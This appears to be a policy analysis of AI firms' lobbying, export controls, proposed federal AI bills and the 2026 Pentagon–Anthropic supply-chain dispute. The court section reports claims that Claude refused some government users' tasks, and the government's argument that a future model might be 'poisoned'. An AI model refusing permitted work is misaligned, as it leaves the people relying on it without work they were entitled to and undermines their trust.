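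| Remote-access rule | Lose some sales to overseas data centers | Lose large Chinese customers; advantage over local rivals in five countries | Chinese rivals can rent less | Same exemption in those countries as large firms | Chinese developers lose rented chips |

The government intended some of these gains. It created the export program to help American companies sell abroad and wrote exemptions for them into the remote-access rule. The diffusion rule had a similar aim. The Biden White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" and described universal approval as a way for trusted companies to expand quickly while frontier training stayed in the United States.

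Other gains were side effects. Cloud companies found new customers after 2022 because Chinese developers could not buy chips. The government certainly did not want this and has now tried to stop it. The advantage that universal approval gave very large cloud companies was probably also a side effect. The percentages limited how much computing power could leave the United States and its closest allies, and happened to allow the largest companies the most chips.

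The benefit to frontier AI firms is harder to classify. Under the diffusion rule, limits on national operators would have kept their computing clusters about a year behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. The remote-access rule is openly meant to make it harder for Chinese companies to train such models. The government designed both rules to hold back the firms' rivals, but its stated reasons were weapons, espionage and cyberattacks rather than American firms' profits. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic gain whatever the motive, but it is unclear how much, because Chinese developers could rent many of the same chips abroad until November 2026.

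According to the Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule. This is some evidence that national security officials decided the rule's direction, though it does not show which companies they consulted.

### Do small firms pay more?

In two surveys from 2026, American technology exporters reported serious trouble with licenses. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* is based on 31 usable responses received between January and March, about two-thirds from the semiconductor industry. Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* reports the results of a July survey by the US-China Business Council, which also had 31 respondents.

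| Finding | CSIS | US-China Business Council |
|---|---|---|
| Long waits | 56% had average reviews of more than 180 days | 66% had licenses pending for at least three months |
| Lost business | 54% had lost business or contracts | 73% had lost sales to Chinese competitors |
| Money at stake | 76% had more than $10 million of exports delayed | 36% had lost at least tens of millions of dollars |

Each percentage is a share of the respondents who answered that question. For questions about money in the CSIS survey, it is a share of those willing to give a figure. Both groups have reasons to complain. CSIS recruited companies through trade associations that care about licensing, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply.

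Licensing has slowed, but by much less in official figures than in the surveys. Zheng reports that the average processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025. That average covers everything the Bureau licenses, while most respondents to the CSIS survey sold semiconductor technology and many sold it to China. Companies with China as a main market reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others, though there were only seven others.

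Neither survey can show whether small firms fare worse. In the CSIS survey, 94% of respondents had more than 500 employees, so only about two were smaller, and Zheng does not divide her results by size. Several of CSIS's respondents had hired law firms with personal connections to Bureau officials just to find out what was happening to their applications. CSIS argues that this puts smaller firms at a disadvantage. That is plausible because such lawyers are expensive, but CSIS inferred it from what large companies said.

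Companies also have fewer formal ways to reach the Bureau than before. Half of the companies in the July survey cited a lack of meetings of its technical advisory committees, where industry used to comment on the rules. This can hurt any company, but one that can pay for good lawyers has another way to reach the Bureau.

Studies of the wider cost to American companies do not show which AI firms gain or lose either. The stock market losses that Crosignani and colleagues measured leave out startups and other private companies, and Basker and Kamal's evidence on the effects of controls concerns trade with Russia, not AI chips.

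A federal law, the Regulatory Flexibility Act, often requires agencies to analyze how a new rule will affect small businesses. The Bureau of Industry and Security prepared no such analysis for its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, which was exempt because the Bureau did not have to propose it for public comment first. There is also still no survey comparing compliance costs across the AI chip supply chain, as a 2007 survey did for the space industry.

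## What have AI firms asked governments to restrict?

AI firms have mostly asked governments to restrict their Chinese rivals. Anthropic wants tight controls on chip exports, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have complained that Chinese developers copy their models. The largest American firms have made few public requests to restrict smaller American companies specifically, though some safety rules they have supported could burden small developers more. They disagree about rules for themselves. Several want federal law to override stricter state laws, while Anthropic and, at times, OpenAI have also asked for new rules that would bind them.

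### Chips

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has been the clearest supporter of chip controls. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to restrict Nvidia's H20, which fell just outside the controls at the time, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). It also wanted foreign governments to sign anti-smuggling agreements before their countries could host certain data centers with more than 50,000 American chips.

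The next month, Anthropic backed the AI diffusion rule in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). It suggested allowing more chips to go to middle-tier countries with secure data centers, but also lowering the number a buyer there could get without a license, because smugglers might split up their orders to stay under the limit. A lower limit would have hurt small foreign buyers most, since they had the most use for the exemption. In its submission to the Commerce Department, Anthropic argued that American dominance in AI depends on keeping an advantage over China in computing power.

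Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, took the opposite view, and in January 2025 it called the diffusion rule misguided and said the rule would weaken American competitiveness. When Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters, Nvidia dismissed the stories as tall tales. Smuggling has since become a serious problem for Nvidia in Washington. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that he had been unaware Nvidia chips were being diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed.

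Microsoft and Google took positions closer to Nvidia's. In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the administration to drop the diffusion rule's limits on the number of chips but keep its security standards. A month later, Google told the White House that export controls overburdened American cloud companies. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* noted that Anthropic's support for stronger controls set it apart from Microsoft and Nvidia.

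Each company's position fits its business. Nvidia sells chips abroad, and Microsoft and Google rent them out in foreign data centers, while Anthropic only uses them.

Some independent experts share Nvidia's concerns. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* warned that the rule would lower demand for American chips and encourage other countries to build computing systems without them. European satellite manufacturers similarly began to sell "ITAR-free" products. The main difference is that Europe could already build good satellites in 1999, while China was well behind in advanced chips when the chip controls began.

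### Copying and publishing models

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that the Chinese company DeepSeek was distilling American models. Anthropic made similar accusations that month against DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, and argued that such distillation strengthened the case for chip controls.

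A law against distillation could also affect American startups, depending on its wording. The leading firms' terms of service already forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model. If Congress made that illegal for everyone, the law would further protect those firms from small American rivals as well as Chinese ones.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in July 2024 that governments should not restrict these models. He said China would probably steal the weights of closed models anyway, and restrictions would mainly hurt American startups and universities. Meta was publishing the weights of its best models. OpenAI, which kept its best models closed, suggested in March 2025 that the United States and its allies ban Chinese models that create security risks. The Chinese firm DeepSeek publishes its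 models' weights, so a ban would have removed a cheap alternative to OpenAI's products.

### Licensing, testing and state laws

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. This is the closest a frontier AI firm has come to asking for the kind of barrier to entry George Stigler described, although Altman said the rules should not burden small companies.

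OpenAI had changed its emphasis by March 2025, when it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google also wanted federal law to override state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a wider shift in those years, as the federal government grew more worried about overregulation and opposed state efforts to regulate frontier AI.

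Anthropic kept asking for some rules that would apply to itself. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), it called for national transparency standards alongside strict export controls. It has also split from Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts Senate proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess whether their models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic was presumably the one in favor, since its own federal proposal also relies on regular outside evaluations.

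That proposal became public on October 16, 2026, when Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing lawmakers a draft bill. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives more of the terms:

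- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.
- An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it.
- The bill would override some state AI laws.

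Anthropic's draft bill would have required outside testing of the company's models while limiting the government's power to stop their release. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Hashim thought the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

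Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put ideas the company had advocated for months into legal language and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and finds it inadequate, because lawmakers tend to treat a company's draft as its actual request. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

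Mandatory evaluations could favor large developers, just as ITAR paperwork favors large exporters. If an evaluation cost $2 million, it would add 0.2% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, but 10% to the cost of one that took $20 million. A threshold such as the diffusion rule's 10²⁶ operations would probably exempt the smaller developer, so the effect depends largely on where lawmakers set the threshold.

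The table sorts the main requests by their effect on the firm that made them:

| Request | Firms | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip controls on China | Anthropic (2025) | Restricts rivals |
| Action against distillation | OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) | Restricts rivals |
| Bans on risky Chinese models | OpenAI (2025) | Restricts rivals |
| Looser chip controls | Nvidia, Microsoft, Google (2025) | Loosens controls on the firm |
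| No restrictions on open-weight models | Meta (2024) | Keeps controls off the firm |
| Federal override of state laws | OpenAI, Google (2025); Anthropic, for some laws (2026) | Loosens controls on the firm |
| Faster permits for data centers' power supply | Anthropic (2025) | Speeds permissions |
| Licensing of powerful models | OpenAI (2023) | Binds the firm and its rivals |
| Transparency rules and outside evaluations | Anthropic (2025, 2026) | Binds the firm and its rivals |

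### Three federal bills

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. OpenAI and Google asked in 2025 for federal law to override state AI laws, but none of the proposals would override stronger state laws.

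| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approval before release | Not required | Required | Not required, but models must meet government safety standards |
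| Other main features | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor.

The FRONTIER Act began as the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages released in June. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, then introduced a narrower bill with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of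 Advanced AI*, 2026). That bill still overrode new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan later dropped that provision in a revision, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

The SAFE and MONITOR proposals came out in the first week of December, so the reaction to earlier bills better shows where the industry stands. NetChoice, a trade group whose members have included Google and Meta, objected to the June draft. Its policy director said the audits and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Anthropic circulated its own, weaker bill. The July version's supporters included Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent testing of AI, according to Capitol Releases.

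OpenAI's position may be shifting again. In early December Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to keep people in control as AI approaches superintelligence. But the White House had already given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, and a company gives up less by supporting a rule when it expects to face one anyway.

Congress has so far been slow to act. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

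### Lobbying and campaign money

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. Spending has continued to grow in 2026:

- OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.
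- Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, as Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported.
- Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, according to Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*. That is about three for every five members of Congress.

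Much of the lobbying money, especially at Meta and Microsoft, goes to subjects other than AI. Anthropic's lobbying is easier to interpret because the company sells little besides AI. It spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, more than OpenAI, and lobbied on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

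Campaign spending is much larger. AI firms, executives and investors had given over $180 million to industry-affiliated groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (late September 2026). Some of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and some to groups that do not disclose their donors. Quartz (July 2026) reported a higher figure, at least $265 million, probably because it included money committed but not yet given.

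Political donations from the AI industry support conflicting policies. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz are major backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC that has opposed candidates who favor strict state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy nonprofit, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money" was against regulation, although Anthropic's donation is small compared with the total.

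### Seats on advisory bodies

AI executives and investors have sat on several official advisory bodies. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google to a board on AI safety and security, which the Trump administration dissolved in January 2025. In March 2026 President Trump named Huang, Zuckerberg, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and the investor Marc Andreessen to his council of advisers on science and technology.

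Andreessen also joined the Defense Policy Board in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer* (2026). His firm has invested in OpenAI and Anduril. Unlike members of the Defense Trade Advisory Group, members of this board are supposed to give their own best judgment and represent no particular point of view.

These bodies give broad advice and do not write export rules, so a seat on one shows that an executive has access to officials, but not that the executive has changed a rule. The Commerce Department's technical advisory committees deal with the rules more directly, though exporters have complained about their lack of meetings.

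### What researchers have found

In January and February 2024, researchers interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions, one of them with a group, for Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and a foundation, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. They named these as the most important channels of influence:

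| Channel | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by promoting voluntary standards | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and working with academics | 10 |
| Choosing what information to release or withhold | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none. The possibility of companies using regulation against competitors came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted it. One said AI developers had not yet commercialized their products successfully, so they had little to protect. The other thought regulation was a trivial barrier for anyone who could pay for a billion-dollar training run.

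The first reason is out of date, since AI developers now sell their models at very large scale. The second still applies to companies building frontier models, but not to a small company that wants to sell a cheaper, less capable one. One former congressional staffer described a more plausible strategy, in which a large company asks the government to require what it already does. This barely changes the company's own costs, but its competitors have to catch up.

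*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Companies' comments contained less evidence than other people's, the opposite of what would be expected if companies were using comments to overwhelm officials with technical material. In comments of the same length, civil society groups and universities cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

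Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, and government sources at more than twice the rate. This may mean that companies leave the more formal arguments to their associations.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through comments alone. They did not measure whether the comments changed any rules. A company that can meet the commerce secretary also has less need to write a well-sourced comment. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

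### Security or self-interest?

Critics of AI regulation often describe an alliance of "Baptists and bootleggers", after the two groups that supported bans on alcohol sales in the American South. Baptists opposed drinking on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted to sell liquor without legal competition. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, applies this to AI, arguing that safety groups convince lawmakers the technology is dangerous and established companies then shape the resulting rules to raise their rivals' costs.

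*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI may be especially prone to regulatory capture because innovation is rapid, officials depend on companies for expertise, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture need not involve corruption, and that lawyers, media companies and health care providers, as well as AI firms, might press a central AI regulator to protect them from competition.

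The security reasons do not depend on the companies' motives. Advanced chips can help China's military whether or not Anthropic profits from the controls, and some people with no AI products to sell, like Bullock, also want federal safety rules. Brookings' case against the diffusion rule likewise does not depend on Nvidia's interests. A company can sincerely ask for a rule that also benefits it, so the benefit is weak evidence about its motives.

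Choices that cost a company money are better evidence of its motives. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, which an executive told the *Financial Times* would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That supports its claim to care about security, although the ban may also have made it harder for Chinese developers to distill its models. Anthropic's confidential draft bill counts somewhat against it, because the bill asked for less than many people expected from the company's public statements. That gap is consistent with the study by Wei and colleagues, which notes that many companies support regulation much more in public than in private.

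Firms' responses to the new bills will help show their motives. The MONITOR Act would create roughly the licensing system that Altman requested in 2023, so OpenAI's response to it will be some evidence of how sincere he was. If a company opposes exemptions for small developers, that would suggest it wants a barrier to entry that covers as many competitors as possible. A company mainly worried about catastrophic risks has little reason to oppose exempting models too weak to cause them.

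Lobbying disclosures are less useful because they do not show what a company asked for. Anthropic and Nvidia, for example, both report lobbying on export controls, although they want opposite policies.

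## How far does the comparison between defense contractors and AI firms hold?

Like the prime contractors, frontier AI firms are few, large and useful to the military. But they sell mostly to private customers, their products go out of date within months, and foreign buyers can download alternatives for free. In 2026 the Pentagon used its security powers against Anthropic, a leading AI firm, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such powers mainly protect companies of its size.

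### Who makes the comparison, and who rejects it

Dubach (2026), in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, argues that AI developers will follow Lockheed's path, only faster. Over about 50 years, which included a government loan guarantee and decades of mergers, Lockheed came to earn 92.5% of its revenue from government contracts. Dubach expects AI firms to consolidate as the contractors did after the "last supper", and notes that the Pentagon's AI budget rose from $1.8 billion to $13.4 billion in fiscal 2026. He says this exceeds Anthropic's annualized revenue, but it is slightly less than the $14 billion he gives for that revenue. The budget increase also fits poorly with his prediction of consolidation, because the contractors merged while the Pentagon was cutting its orders.

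Other critics worry more about AI firms' political standing than their military sales, and their concerns could apply even to a company that sold nothing to the Pentagon. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *National Security Case for AI* (2024) warns against unregulated "national champions", dominant firms whose success the government treats as the country's own. It proposes publicly owned AI capacity and rules like those for public utilities instead. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows AI firms using the language of national security to pursue ordinary business aims. OpenAI, for example, argued that state AI laws could undermine national security.

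Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, rejects the comparison. In *The national security case for public AI*, he replies to the Vanderbilt paper that American AI firms face competition from around the world. If they lose their edge, he expects the cause to be faster rivals abroad rather than easy money from government contracts. His *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) adds that defense procurement is only one way for a government to work with industry. The Department of Energy has long hired outside organizations to run its national laboratories and companies such as IBM to build their computers. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) also finds that AI firms differ from traditional contractors in their talent, business model and relationship with the Pentagon.

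*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that AI firms are still independent of the government but may become more closely intertwined with it. Foreign governments may link the firms to state power even before that happens. The paper cites research on Chinese military analysts, who treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as a sign of American state power.

### Buyers, and why there are so few sellers

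More than a billion people use AI, while a company that builds a fighter aircraft has one main customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. Spending the full amount would have come to $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the revenue figure that Dubach gives. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same ceiling. Carril and Duggan think the government holds down the primes' prices by threatening to withhold the next order. It cannot do that to an AI firm from which it buys so little.

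The reasons for concentration differ too. The prime contractors merged as their market shrank, whereas demand for AI is growing fast. There are few frontier AI firms because a training run can cost a billion dollars and experienced researchers are scarce. When two missile makers merged in the 1990s, a new company was unlikely to replace the one that disappeared. New AI firms with enough money and talent still appear, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, which emerged despite American chip controls.

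### What the government controls

ITAR covers what the primes make, so the primes apply for the licenses and know the rules better than almost anyone. The chip controls mostly cover hardware that frontier AI firms buy or rent, so Nvidia and the cloud companies deal with the licensing. On export controls, Nvidia therefore resembles Lockheed Martin more than Anthropic does, and like the primes it has mostly asked for looser rules.

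A control on model weights would bring frontier AI firms closer to the prime contractors' position, but the government has dropped the one it had. Weights are also much harder to keep track of than weapons, because a thief who copies them can make as many further copies as he likes. Most customers, however, never receive the weights. They use the model over the internet, and the developer can cut them off at any time. A defense contractor cannot easily do that once it has delivered a fighter jet.

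### How fast products age

A major weapon takes more than 12 years on average to deliver, and air forces may then fly an aircraft for decades, but AI developers replace their best models within months. An export license for military goods normally lasts four years, so a license for an AI model on the same terms could outlast several generations of models.

AI models and chips are replaced quickly, which makes it harder for firms to rely on a protected position. A prime contractor that wins a fighter competition can expect years of orders for upgrades and spare parts, but an AI firm that wins a large customer has to keep its model competitive or risk losing that customer the following year. Fast replacement also makes slow licensing more damaging. A six-month delay hardly matters to a submarine program, but it could use up most of the time in which a model or chip is among the best available.

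### Can foreign buyers switch?

An open-weight model from China or the French company Mistral is the closest AI equivalent to an "ITAR-free" satellite. A foreign company can download one and run it in its own data center without asking an American supplier for anything.

In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the leading American models. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models.

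For many customers, a model that is somewhat worse and much cheaper is good enough. An insurer that wants summaries of its claims does not need the best model, whereas an air force with the second-best fighter may lose. Switching models also costs less than switching fighters. The insurer has to test the new model and adjust some software, while the air force has to retrain pilots and mechanics and buy new spare parts. Some governments will not trust a Chinese model with sensitive work, but they can use one from the French firm Mistral.

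Export controls on commercial satellites are therefore a better guide than those on fighter jets to what strict controls on American AI models would do. Many foreign customers would probably switch to models from other countries.

Chips are harder to replace, and even a downloaded Chinese model needs them to run. A European satellite maker could escape ITAR by leaving out American parts, but Chinese AI developers still depend heavily on American chips. The remote-access rule of November 2026 makes it harder for them to rent those chips abroad. The United States can therefore slow the development of Chinese alternatives to its models, but it could not do the same with European satellites.

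### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was a willing military supplier before the dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

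In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing laws were not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to have a veto over lawful military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends that position for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but thinks a vendor the military relies on creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

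On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defense. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

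Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3, under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

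Anthropic had to sue in two courts, because each law sends challenges to a different one. The courts reached opposite conclusions:

| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a 2010 provision on the Pentagon's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose actions count as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
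| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Result | Designation, government-wide ban and contractor boycott unlawful | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain lawful |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. The 2018 Act covers the risk that someone may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to include restrictions that a supplier imposes openly and without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion through deception.

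The judges also saw the facts differently. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority noted that Claude had refused some tasks from government users, and that a disagreement about an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. Lin found that the refusals the government emphasized occurred while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation. By the time Lin ruled, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on military systems, and argued instead that a future version might be "poisoned".

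The exclusion from Pentagon work remains in force. In April, after preliminary rulings by both courts, the government technology news site MeriTalk reported that defense contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, and that other agencies could keep working with Anthropic. The later rulings largely kept this arrangement. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government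 to appeal Lin's decision.

Government officials have not taken a single position on Anthropic. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September Michael insisted Anthropic was still a designated risk, despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

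### Does such pressure turn AI firms into contractors?

A defender of the comparison could reply that this is how governments turn companies into contractors. On this view, other AI firms saw what happened to Anthropic, so they will accept the Pentagon's terms and gradually become as tied to it as the prime contractors are.

Since January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth has required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, and he told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In its petition for rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warns that the appeals ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association that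 supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint.

The Pentagon could also threaten far more of Anthropic's revenue than it supplied directly. Many of the company's customers are defense contractors, and Hegseth ordered them to stop buying from Anthropic for any purpose. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that restoring all the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A firm could easily give up 0.7% of its sales, but it would be much more reluctant to lose billions, especially if it was about to sell shares to the public.

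Even so, Anthropic did refuse, and it kept most of its business. Lockheed Martin could hardly do the same, since it has few other customers for fighter jets. AI firms may also be hard to command. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former technical worker at a frontier lab, writing as jhallard, accepts that a determined government can rewrite the law to get its way but calls the labs "fickle and temperamental beasts", unlike steel foundries. A government that takes over a foundry still has the furnaces if the managers quit, but if a lab's researchers quit, it has a model that will soon be out of date.

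AI firms' ties to the state also differ from regulatory capture, in which the firms would have shaped the Pentagon's rules to suit themselves. Here the Pentagon imposed its terms on them. Their dependence might turn into influence later, as they gain allies among the officers who use their models. OpenAI benefited when its rival Anthropic was excluded, but no evidence has emerged that OpenAI asked for the exclusion, and some of its employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

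### Which restraints could work for AI?

Some of the features that limit companies' influence over arms controls could carry over to AI, though they would need to work faster.

Technical thresholds for AI need scheduled reviews much more often than the Munitions List does, perhaps every six months, and the reviews need to consider additions as well as removals. As developers get better results from the same amount of computing, a limit based on training computation, such as the diffusion rule's 10²⁶ operations, can miss the models it was meant to cover.

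The diffusion rule also exempted models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so its threshold would rise as open-weight models improved. This resembles the satellite reform's test of whether foreign customers could get the same thing elsewhere. The exemption would stop the government from restricting what anyone can download, but it would also let a Chinese developer loosen American controls by publishing a stronger open-weight model.

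The Defense Trade Advisory Group's past rosters included no human rights or arms control organizations. A committee on AI exports could reserve seats for small developers, independent security researchers and people with no product to sell. The 2015 dispute over intrusion software is a good precedent for including researchers, who pointed out a problem that officials had missed. But a balanced committee achieves little if it rarely meets, or if the largest firms can take their requests straight to a cabinet secretary.

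The satellite reforms removed some of the costs that fell hardest on small companies. For AI, the government could set deadlines for chip license decisions, so that applicants would not need well-connected lawyers to learn the status of their applications. It could also pay for safety evaluations of small developers' models. Exempting small orders from licensing would be simpler, but smugglers could split large orders to qualify.

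The Pentagon's regulations require its intelligence under secretary to assess a supply-chain risk before a designation under Section 3252. Lin found that Michael wrote the assessment of Anthropic instead, while he was negotiating the company's contract. Having different officials assess risks and negotiate contracts would protect companies from retaliation. It would also guard against favoritism, because an official who does both can clear a friendly supplier as easily as he can punish a stubborn one.

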